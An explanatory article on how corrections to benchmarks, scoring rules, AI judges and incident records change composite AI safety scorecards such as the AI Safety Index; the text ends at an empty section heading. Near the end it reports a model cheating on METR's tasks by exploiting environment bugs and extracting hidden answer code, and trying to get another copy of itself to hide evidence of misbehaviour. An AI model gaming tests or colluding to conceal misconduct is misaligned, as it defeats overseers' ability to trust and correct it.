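# How Revisions to Input Data Change Composite AI Safety Scorecards

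## How AI safety scorecards turn many measurements into one score

An AI safety scorecard is a published set of scores, grades or ranks for AI developers or their models. Its makers collect several measurements, put them on a common scale and combine them into one figure for each developer or model. Statisticians call such a figure a composite index. The oldest well-known ones rank countries on matters such as human development or corruption. AI safety scorecards mostly rank companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They mix safety test results with the wording of company policies, answers to questionnaires and records of incidents.

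Those inputs can change after publication, such as when a research team finds a fault in a test and runs it again, or a company answers a question it had left blank. The final score can then change even though no company has become safer or less safe. The size of the change depends on how the scorecard's makers combined the inputs. No published study appears to have measured this effect for an AI safety scorecard, so the evidence has to come from the scorecards' published numbers, research on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and the longer record of country indices.

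### The arithmetic

An indicator is one measured item that enters a scorecard: the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, say, or a yes/no finding on whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy. Indicators come in different units, so the makers first normalise them, which means putting them on a common scale. A common method is min-max scaling, which sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1:

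z = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If the worst model on a test refuses 40% of harmful requests and the best refuses 90%, a model that refuses 80% scores (80 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.8. The limits can come from the data, as here, or the scorecard's makers can fix them in advance, for instance at 0% and 100%.

Next comes aggregation, the rule that combines the normalised indicators. The usual rule is a weighted mean:

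S_i = Σ_j w_j z_ij

Here S_i is the score of developer i, z_ij is that developer's normalised value on indicator j, and w_j is the weight of indicator j, with the weights adding up to 1. A weighted mean lets a good result make up for a bad one. With equal weights, a developer with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.5, the same as a developer with 0.5 twice. To reduce this effect, scorecard makers can use a geometric mean (for two indicators, the square root of their product), which gives the first developer only 0.3. Others average each developer's ranks across the indicators. Sorting the final scores gives the overall ranking, which doesn't show how far apart neighbouring developers' scores are.

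Many scorecards apply the weighted mean in layers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, prints the weights for each layer in its grading sheet *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The sheet gives Anthropic 50% for how well it covers the risks known from the literature and 10% for how well it justifies leaving risks out. Each item counts for half of its group, so the group gets 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. The group counts for 40% of the heading "Risk Identification", which counts for 25% of the total. Each of the two items therefore has an effective weight of 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 5% of the total. If a second reader of the same documents raised Anthropic's 10% to 50%, the total would rise by two percentage points.

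### Four designs

Published scorecards differ most in who or what combines the measurements. The AI Safety Index, also from the Future of Life Institute, relies on experts, who read a file of evidence on each company and award letter grades. The indicators organise the evidence, but no formula turns them into a grade.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is a checklist of 100 yes/no indicators covering what a developer discloses about the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use. Every z is 0 or 1, every weight is 1/100, and the score is the number of items the developer satisfies. Correcting one finding moves a developer's score by exactly one point, and anyone can trace that point to the item. Average scores fell in the 2025 edition, when the indicators had also changed. The index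 measures openness, which is related to safety but distinct from it, so a candid developer of a dangerous model could score well.

HELM Safety, from the same Stanford centre, tests each language model on five existing safety benchmarks. These cover, among other things, social bias, compliance with harmful requests and needless refusal of harmless ones. Each result is put on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the plain mean. Other language models judge many of the free-text answers. The choice of judge is therefore also an input, because a different judge could give the same answers different marks.

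In the Epoch Capabilities Index, a statistical model does the combining. This index measures capability and not safety, but its method would suit safety benchmarks too, and its makers at the research organisation Epoch AI face the same problem of patchy data. They assume that each AI model m has one hidden level of ability, C_m, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b, which is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. The expected result is

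σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together fit all the observed results best. Models need not have taken the same tests, which is the great convenience of the method. The price is that everything hangs together. A corrected result for one model can shift the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the scores of models that nobody has tested again.

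A scorecard can also leave its measurements uncombined. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, covers 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In early December 2026, the tracker's front page showed a separate result for each benchmark and no combined score. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Gray Swan lists a 1.4% chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical misuse, and a 0.8% share of runs in which the model cheated on an ordinary task. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 8.0%. Anyone who wanted a single score would have to decide how to weight chemical misuse against cheating. They would also have to fill in missing results, because Gray Swan has 16 results for the first model and eight for the second. Without a combined score, a correction to one benchmark affects only that benchmark's result. The tracker still does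 some averaging, since the cheating figure is a mean over 25 scenarios.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, step by step

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition. An edition here means one published issue with its own data, indicators, list of companies and method. In early December, the institute's home page still featured the July edition, with no sign of a Winter 2026 edition.

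The institute began with 37 indicators. It kept 35 from the previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and on military use of AI. The indicators fall into six domains of unequal size:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, user privacy |
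| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How a company's published policy identifies and treats risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling very advanced AI, safety research |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published system prompts, voluntary commitments |

The institute then chose nine companies, partly from the 11 April 2026 version of the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models by capability. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it in for one more edition.

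Staff then gathered public documents, press reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026, and on 20 April they sent the companies a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time since the index began that xAI had not answered. Not answering can lower a company's score because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators under Information Sharing, and because an unanswered question may leave a gap in the evidence for other indicators. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

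Seven outside experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies. Each expert covered the domains closest to their own field and gave every company one letter per domain, judged against an absolute standard and not against the other companies. The institute converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 0 for an F through 2.0 for a C to 4.3 for an A+. It averages the experts' grades within each domain, then takes the plain average of the six domains. In symbols:

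S_i = (1/6) Σ_d (1/n_d) Σ_r g_ird

where g_ird is the grade that reviewer r gave company i in domain d, and n_d is the number of reviewers who graded that domain.

This formula does not include the indicators. The Future of Life Institute set no fixed weights for them, so each reviewer decided what mattered most within a domain. Each domain counts for one sixth of the score, however many indicators it has. A reviewer who weighted indicators equally within each domain would therefore give each of the four safety framework indicators two and a half times the influence of each of the ten information sharing indicators. It is unknown whether any reviewer did this, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. An outsider cannot correct an indicator and recalculate the score, as they could with a checklist.

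These are the overall results:

| Rank | Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| 2 | OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| 4 | Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| 5 | Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| 6 | Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| 7 | xAI | 0.65 | F |
| 8 | DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| 9 | Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The ranks hide very uneven gaps. Google DeepMind is 0.69 ahead of Meta, while Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01.

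Converting scores to letters also loses information. On the grade-point scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- 2.7. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B-, but the company got a C+, which suggests that the institute rounds scores down to a letter grade rather than to the nearest one. All nine grades in the table fit that rule, as do the eight in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's winter *AI Safety Index* (2025). OpenAI's score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28 between the two editions, but its grade dropped from C+ to C. The institute's own account of the 2026 results is inconsistent about that grade, listing 2.28 as a C in the table and a C+ in the text beside it.

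The published domain letters are also too coarse to reproduce the overall scores. Anthropic's six letters (C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+) average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. Such a difference is expected if the institute averages the unrounded domain scores before converting them to letters. Under that rule, Anthropic's overall score could be anywhere between 2.55 and 2.90 given its six letters, a range wider than the gap between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores.

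### Inputs from other organisations

Much of the evidence behind these grades comes from other groups. Four of the nine indicators under Current Harms are outside benchmarks or collections of them. Two are from Stanford, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, the second of which is based on government regulations and company policies. The other two are TrustLLM, which tests several dimensions of trustworthiness, and a set maintained by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. For the Safety Frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used the indicator set and underlying evidence of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, but had its own reviewers do the scoring. The institute took its record of technical safety research partly from the website AI Lab Watch, which was last updated in September 2025, and added newer work itself. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, another nonprofit, supported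 the research on whistleblowing policies.

A correction at one of these organisations can therefore affect the AI Safety Index indirectly. If Stanford's researchers correct an error in one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, a model's mean score changes by a fifth of the correction, and the new mean becomes part of the evidence for the index's next edition. A reviewer then considers it alongside eight other indicators and uses judgement to decide whether to change the company's grade. If the grade changes, averaging across reviewers reduces the effect, and the domain then counts for one sixth of the total score.

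In their comments, several reviewers played down benchmarks, and one described passing them as clearing "basic functionality". Lawsuits and other documented harms lowered the grades of companies that had tested well. A modest benchmark correction would therefore probably have little effect on the grade of a company like OpenAI, because other evidence carries more weight. Alibaba Cloud's score is more sensitive to such a correction. Reviewers called its benchmark performance stronger than they had expected, and its C- for Current Harms is its best grade in any domain, accounting for about a third of its overall score. It is also 0.01 behind the company ranked just above it.

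The institute closed its evidence on 3 June 2026 and gave it to the reviewers the same day, so upstream corrections made after that date don't change the published grades until someone reopens them or a new edition appears. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July, and since then anyone comparing the two scorecards has been comparing company policies as they stood at different times.

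## What a data revision is and how it differs from a change in performance

Every measurement in a scorecard has both a date it describes and a date it was recorded. The makers' files can show one value for a model's March 2026 refusal rate in June and another in December, after the team behind the test has found a fault in the test. Economists have long tracked the two dates separately, because governments revise figures such as gross domestic product (GDP) for years after first publishing them.

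The date that a measurement describes is its reference period, t. The full dataset as it stood on a given recording date is a vintage, v. Let x_ij(t, v) be the value of indicator j for developer i in period t, as it appears in vintage v. The data revision between an earlier vintage v1 and a later vintage v2 is then

r_ij = x_ij(t, v2) − x_ij(t, v1)

The two terms have the same developer, indicator and reference period and differ only in vintage. *Is Macroeconomic Research Robust to Alternative Data Sets?* (Croushore and Stark, 2002) defines revisions to economic data in almost the same notation.

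Official statisticians often use "revision" more broadly. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts a change in concepts or definitions as a "major revision", alongside the arrival of new census data. The narrower meaning is more useful for a scorecard, because a new definition doesn't show that the old value was wrong. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) give the example of a decision to count homemakers' unpaid work in gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP. GNP would jump even though no measurement had improved. They excluded such changes from their study by using series with constant definitions.

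An early case from American GDP, which Croushore (2009), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, reproduces, shows how revisions and real growth get mixed up. The figures are in billions of constant dollars:

| Reference period | Value in the November 1965 vintage | Value in the February 1966 vintage |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 1965 | 609.1 | 613.0 |
| Fourth quarter of 1965 | not yet available | 621.7 |

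The first row shows a revision of 3.9, and the last column shows growth of 8.7 between the two quarters. Someone who had kept only the first figure published for each quarter would subtract 609.1 from 621.7 and get 12.6, nearly a third of which is revision. A reader who compares two editions of a scorecard usually has only the first published figures too.

### Four parts of a published change

A scorecard's editions can differ in more than data. The makers may drop an indicator or alter a weight, which is a method change. They may also add or remove developers, and where they take the limits of min-max scaling from the data, a newcomer at the bottom of the range raises everyone else. The published change in a developer's score is therefore

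published change = real change + data revision + method change + effect of entrants and leavers

To make this exact, write the score of one developer as S(t, v, m, D), where m is the method and D is the set of scored developers. The first edition uses t1, v1, m1 and D1, and the second uses t2, v2, m2 and D2. Changing one of the four at a time gives

data revision = S(t1, v2, m1, D1) − S(t1, v1, m1, D1)

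real change = S(t2, v2, m1, D1) − S(t1, v2, m1, D1)

method change = S(t2, v2, m2, D1) − S(t2, v2, m1, D1)

entrants and leavers = S(t2, v2, m2, D2) − S(t2, v2, m2, D1)

When the four lines are added up, the scores in between cancel and only the published change is left.

Take an invented scorecard with three developers, A, B and C, and two equally weighted indicators. One is the share of harmful requests refused, scaled between the lowest and highest values in the data. The other is the share of policy items that a developer satisfies, which is 0.4 for B throughout. A refuses 90% of harmful requests and C refuses 50%, also throughout. B's score then moves as follows:

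| Step | B's refusal rate | Scaled value | B's score | Part of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, for 2025 | 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | |
| The test's authors correct B's 2025 result | 74% | 0.60 | 0.50 | Data revision, +0.05 |
| B refuses more requests in 2026 | 78% | 0.70 | 0.55 | Real change, +0.05 |
| The makers cut the weight of refusals from 1/2 to 1/3 | 78% | 0.70 | 0.50 | Method change, −0.05 |
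| Developer D enters with a refusal rate of 10% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.55 | Entrant, +0.05 |

B's published score rises by 0.10, and B's own behaviour accounts for half of that.

The size of each part depends on the order of the steps. The four-point correction accounts for 0.05 under the first edition's weights and limits, but would account for about 0.017 under the second edition's, because refusals count for less there and D has widened the scale. Anyone who publishes such a breakdown should therefore state the order of the steps.

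The "real change" in the identity is also only the change on record. A model's answers vary by chance, and any test uses a limited sample of the requests that people might make. If x*(t) is the true value and u(t, v) the error that remains in vintage v, then

x(t2, v2) − x(t1, v2) = [x*(t2) − x*(t1)] + [u(t2, v2) − u(t1, v2)]

Only the first bracket is a change in behaviour. If B's test had used 100 independently drawn requests each year, the standard error of the difference between 74% and 78% would be about six points, so B's apparent improvement could easily be luck. Güdemann and Münnich (2023) raise the same problem for country indices in *Quality and Sensitivity of Composite Indicators for Sustainable Development*, where they note that sampling error alone can raise a composite score without any significant improvement in the country's performance. Sampling noise can also cause a data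 revision when a team reruns an old test on the same model and replaces the first result.

### Why two editions are not enough

Comparing two editions gives one difference per developer, but the identity splits that difference into four unknown parts. To separate them, a reader needs scores that editions don't normally include. The most important is S(t1, v2, m1, D1), which is last year's score recalculated from the current version of last year's data. A US federal guideline cited by the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology partly addresses this by asking agencies to print the previous figures beside the revised ones for their main totals.

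Even that may not be enough when several things change at once. Ireland's Central Statistics Office notes that data producers often use a major revision to improve their methods, so such revisions commonly have more than one cause. Croushore and Stark had quarterly vintages of American data going back to 1965, but still found it difficult to separate revisions due to new information from those due to new definitions.

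Expert grading makes it harder to tell a data revision from a change in performance. OpenAI's score in the AI Safety Index fell by 0.03 between the last two editions, but the Future of Life Institute also added two indicators and gathered new evidence. To recalculate the old score from corrected evidence, the institute would have to ask the earlier reviewers to grade it again, because their judgement is part of the method. What those reviewers had learned since then could also affect the new grades.

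### News and noise

Where makers keep old vintages, readers can use the revisions to judge how far to trust a first figure. Mankiw and Shapiro describe two extreme cases.

A revision is called news when the first figure P is the best forecast of the final figure F that anyone could have made at the time. The revision R = F − P then comes entirely from information that arrived later, so it is uncorrelated with P. A revision is called noise when F is the truth and P is the truth plus an unrelated error u, so that P = F + u. The revision removes the error, so R = −u. It is uncorrelated with F but predictable from P, because an unusually high first figure probably contains a positive error.

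Each case has its own regression, in which e is whatever the straight line leaves unexplained:

R = α + βP + e (news implies α = 0 and β = 0)

R = γ + δF + e (noise implies δ = 0)

Under noise, the slope β in the first regression is −Var(u) / (Var(F) + Var(u)). The larger the error relative to the true differences, the closer the slope gets to −1 and the less informative a first figure is. The spread of the figures also helps distinguish news from noise. It grows with revision under news, since a good forecast varies less than what it forecasts, and shrinks under noise as the errors disappear.

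Here are invented refusal rates for four developers, with the same numbers in both halves of the table but the first and final figures swapped:

| Developer | Noise: first | Noise: final | Revision | News: first | News: final | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 50 | 60 | +10 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| L | 70 | 60 | −10 | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| M | 70 | 80 | +10 | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| N | 90 | 80 | −10 | 80 | 90 | +10 |

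Every revision is ten points. In the noise half, the first regression gives α = 35 and β = −0.5, so a first figure of 90 predicts a revision of 35 − 45 = −10. The second regression gives δ = 0. In the news half, α and β are both 0 and δ is 0.5. A reader who sees N's first figure of 90 should therefore expect a final figure of 80 in the noise half and 90 in the news half. The early leader on a noisy indicator will tend to drop when the data are revised, even though it has not become less safe.

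Mankiw and Shapiro ran these tests on American GNP growth from 1976 to 1982. The revisions were large enough that if the estimate published 15 days after a quarter showed no growth, one could be only 80% confident that the final figure would fall between −2.8% and +2.8% at an annual rate. The first figures hardly predicted the revisions, and the standard deviation of growth in current dollars rose from 4.0 points in the earliest estimate to 5.7 in the final one. Both results are consistent with the revisions being news. But the sample had fewer than thirty quarters, so failing to find predictability is limited evidence that there was none. One small revision, between the second and third monthly estimates, was predictable.

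Earlier work by Mankiw, Shapiro and a colleague had found that revisions to the American money stock, by contrast, looked like noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that procedure may explain the difference. Staff at the agency that produced the GNP figures met to evaluate and adjust them before release. The Federal Reserve both measured the money stock and tried to control it, so it may have been reluctant to use discretion in its estimates.

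The American GNP result does not hold in every country. Faust, Rogers and Wright (2000), in *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements*, applied the first regression to seven large economies. The first announced figure explained about 2% of the variation in revisions in the United States and 62% in Italy. Revisions in Japan and Britain were also highly predictable. In Japan, the last growth figure announced before a national election was about one percentage point more optimistic, at an annual rate, than in other quarters, but they found no such effect elsewhere. Revisions to a single series can also behave like news at first and like noise later. For American consumer spending, Croushore and Stark found that the spread of growth rates rose in the first year of revisions, as news would imply, and fell afterwards, as noise would.

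Benchmark results that go into a scorecard straight from a test run are produced more like money stock figures, so noise is the more natural guess for their revisions. Revisions to expert grades might behave more like news if reviewers discount surprising results. Nobody appears to have tested either guess, and there are few data to test them with. Nine companies with one revision each would give nine observations, which would not be independent if a single faulty test had affected all nine companies. *Revision analysis tool with JDemetra+ version 3.x algorithms*, rjdverse's guide to revision software, adds that changes in method or definition can produce a non-zero average revision for valid reasons, so the test also needs a constant method. The answer would matter for simulating future revisions, because extreme first figures should be pulled back towards the average only if the revisions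 are noise.

### Hard cases

A real change is a change in what a scorecard's makers want an indicator to measure, such as safety or disclosure. The same event can therefore be a data revision on one scorecard and a real change on another. The four cases here are hypothetical.

If an incident from 2025 becomes public in 2026, it belongs to 2025 on a safety scorecard. Changing the 2025 value from no incidents to one is a data revision, and the company may have been just as safe in 2026 as before. If the scorecard's makers enter the incident under 2026 because they learned of it then, the scorecard will show a decline in the wrong year. On a disclosure scorecard, an announcement by the company is a real change in 2026. If a journalist uncovered the incident instead, the company disclosed nothing in either year. Its 2025 disclosure value may then need to be revised downward, because the makers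 had assumed there was nothing to disclose.

Suppose a company's whistleblowing policy took effect in 2025 but was not published until 2026. A safety scorecard that recorded "no policy" for 2025 was wrong, and changing that entry to "yes" is a data revision. A disclosure scorecard was right to record a zero for 2025, and its move to one in 2026 reflects a real change in performance. Revising the safety entry requires evidence that the policy was in force in 2025, which may be no more than the company's word. Publication can also improve safety, since employees can more easily hold a company to a policy that outsiders can read. In that case, safety performance also improved in 2026.

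A company may leave a survey question blank one year and answer it the next. If the new answer describes only current practice, the earlier year stays blank. If it also covers the earlier year, a safety scorecard can fill the gap, and that is a data revision. There is no earlier answer to subtract, so the size of the revision depends on what the scorecard's makers put in place of the blank. If they scored it as zero, the revision can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, which makes it partly predictable. American statisticians often fill such gaps in GDP with forecasts based on related data, as Croushore describes. When the scorecard is measuring disclosure, the blank correctly recorded that the company had not answered, and the later answer is a real change in the second year. The AI Safety Index uses the survey both as evidence of practice and as a measure of disclosure, so one late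 answer could be a revision and a real change at once.

Suppose a developer updates a model without announcing it or changing the model's name. Testers run the same benchmark in March and September, and the refusal rate rises from 80% to 88%. If the update caused the rise, the model's performance changed, and the March figure is still correct for March. Scorecard makers who overwrite it with the September figure would be treating an improvement as the correction of an error. From outside, however, an update can look the same as sampling noise or a change in the testing software. Repeated runs help testers identify noise, and rescoring saved answers from March with the new software helps them check whether the software changed the marks. On a disclosure scorecard, the unannounced update does not improve the developer's openness. If the makers had given the developer credit for announcing all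 changes to its models, they now have to withdraw that credit for the period of the update, and this correction is a data revision.

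## Why the inputs to AI safety scorecards get revised

Most revisions start with the organisation that ran a test. Its staff may find a wrong answer in the key, a mistake in their statistics or a scoring rule that rewards luck. The best-documented cases come from tests of mathematics, programming and puzzle-solving, which measure capability rather than safety. Safety tests use similar scoring rules and statistics, so they can go wrong in similar ways. Many also rely on AI judges, which give the test makers another reason to revise.

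### Wrong answer keys and broken tests

FrontierMath began as a set of 350 very hard mathematics problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A human review raised the figure to 42% a month later. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. In the hardest tier, Epoch removed seven of the 50 problems and corrected 12 others.

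Scores on the new version were higher across the board, but the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A little arithmetic shows how both can happen. Suppose that a share e of the problems has a wrong answer in the key, and that a model can solve a share a of all problems. It gets no credit for a right answer to a faulty problem, and it would rarely hit on the key's wrong answer by accident. Its measured score is then about

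a × (1 − e)

With e = 0.42, a model that can solve 90% of the problems scores about 52%, and a model that can solve 50% scores 29%. Correcting the key adds 38 points to the first score and 21 to the second. Their order stays the same, but the gap grows from 23 points to 40. The real effect was probably smaller, since some errors may not have lowered a model's score.

Faults in programming tests can raise or lower scores. SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-bench Pro, use hidden tests to check a model's changes to the code of real software projects. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after finding that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass because they knew details that the hidden tests required but the instructions left out. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too.

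OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit, which began with an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, counting 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Experienced software engineers, working five to a task, counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Some hidden tests were so strict that they rejected working code, while others checked so little that incomplete code could pass.

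The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If exactly 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of them must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Its score on the sound tasks alone could be anywhere from about 72% to 100%, so removing the broken tasks could raise or lower its score.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro but did not publish corrected scores with the audit. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Scorecard makers who had used the benchmark therefore had no revised values to enter, and could either keep results they knew to be faulty or leave a gap.

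### Changes in estimation and scoring

A mistake can also enter after the marking, when researchers turn many marks into one figure. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time that a human expert would need, at which the model has an estimated 50% chance of success. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

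p = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve and σ is the logistic function. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records a correction on 3 March 2026. METR (2026) explained later that month that the fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve too flat.

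The mistaken penalty flattened the curves, which made time horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. A strong model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, so its results mainly fix the upper part of the curve, and a flatter curve falls from there to 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails at most tasks, and its flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Removing the penalty cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

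That is small compared with the remaining uncertainty. METR's confidence intervals often run from about half the estimate to twice the estimate. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven. The task lengths are also uncertain. In its expanded task set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest.

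The longest times in noisy data tend to be overestimates, and METR's researchers think this inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. One rough adjustment lowers those horizons by about 30%, though the researchers could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Mankiw and Shapiro would call this part of the error noise, so readers can expect future corrections of it to lower the strongest models' figures.

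Scoring rules can change too. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts AI models into unfamiliar games without instructions. The score for a completed level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a human needed and a is the number the model needed. At launch in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best official score, 0.37%. In the revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 has the best launch score, 0.50%, and Gemini has 0.40%.

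Between the two versions, the foundation changed two rules, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates to 14 April. It began taking h from the median human player instead of the second-best, and it raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline changed because players in at least one level had to make an early choice blindly, and that choice could rule out the shortest solution. A lucky player could therefore set a standard that others would not reach through skill alone.

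Squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions makes the score more sensitive to which human is the baseline. If the second-best player needed 10 actions on a level, the median player 15 and the model 100, switching the baseline from the second-best player to the median raises the model's score for that level from 1% to 2.25%. The gain differs between levels, so the ranking of two models that completed different levels can reverse.

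These two changes don't explain why the score of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 fell to 0.20%. Neither can lower a score when the same run is scored again, because the median player never needs fewer actions than the second-best player, and a higher limit can only add credit. Something else must have changed, perhaps because the foundation ran the model again. The change log also lists new versions of 15 games, but all of them are in the public demonstration set, which doesn't count towards official scores. ARC Prize put the net effect at half a percentage point for both humans and AI, but that can't be true of the official AI scores, since the leader's entire revised score is half a point.

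A new human baseline isn't a data revision in the narrow sense, because it redefines what the benchmark measures. Scorecard makers who copy the published results may not notice the difference, since a new baseline and a corrected error both give them a new number for the same model and date.

Sometimes the right rule is a matter of judgement, and the choice can matter more than any of these corrections. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

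| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It published them together, so none is a revision of another. But a scorecard can use only one, and if its makers later switched from the first treatment to the last, the recorded value would rise at least 23-fold.

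### AI judges

A safety test often has no answer key, so an AI judge decides whether each reply to a harmful request is itself harmful. Testers who replace the judge or reword its instructions can get different results from the same replies.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured the effect of rewording. Zhang collected replies from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench, which is also one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged all the replies under 12 sets of instructions, which shared one definition of harm. Half of them told the judge to split a reply into separate claims and assess each one, and half told it to assess the reply as a whole. These are the shares of harmful replies under two of the 12:

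| Model | Judge splits the reply into claims | Judge assesses the whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 29.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Claude Sonnet looks safer than GLM-5 in the first column but less safe in the second. DeepSeek's rate varied by 24.2 points across all 12 sets of instructions. Among instructions that used the same approach, wording alone accounted for up to 20.1 points of variation. Rankings were steadier than rates. DeepSeek was always the least safe model and MiniMax was almost always the safest, while the models in the middle changed places.

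The effect of the judge's instructions depended on the subject of the request. For requests involving copyright, the share of replies judged harmful varied by 39.6 points, probably because people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. For harassment, the share didn't vary because the judge found no harmful replies under any of the instructions.

Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with the judge's, so the experiment can't show which instructions are most accurate. Claude Sonnet also judged its own replies as well as its competitors', which could bias its own rate but can't explain why DeepSeek's rate nearly tripled between the most lenient instructions and the strictest.

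Replacing the judge can have a similar effect. *MUSE* (2026), a paper on a platform for safety tests, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as judges of the same 190 conversation turns. GPT-4o counted 12.1% of them as full compliance with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 counted 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o found it and GPT-5.2 did not. Testers who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 would report that full compliance had fallen by more than half, although the replies were the same.

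Changing the judge can also reverse the order of two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which an attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

These are experiments, not corrections to a published scorecard, so they show how large such a revision could be but not how often one happens. In HELM Safety, a 20-point revision to a model's HarmBench result would change its overall score by four points.

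### Late reports of incidents

Incident records change because incidents often become public after a delay. Let G(d) be the share of incidents that become public within d days. If a company had N incidents in a given month, a scorecard with an evidence cutoff d days later will include about N × G(d) of them.

Suppose that half of all incidents become public within a month and 90% within six months. Company A had ten incidents in December and company B had ten in May. A scorecard that closes in early June will record about nine for A and five for B, so B will look much safer. Later reports will add one incident to A's record and five to B's. Such revisions mostly raise the counts, because people add forgotten or hidden incidents far more often than they delete false ones. The lag can also differ between companies, which makes a company that reports promptly look worse than one that keeps quiet.

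METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how such a lag can arise. A company that finds an incident in its own systems can largely decide when, or whether, outsiders learn of it. While monitoring the model inside the company, OpenAI had found several incidents, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI shared them with METR under a confidentiality agreement and had to approve METR's post before publication. The post appeared on 26 June 2026, more than three weeks after the Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence for its summer index.

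### Errors that affect many developers at once

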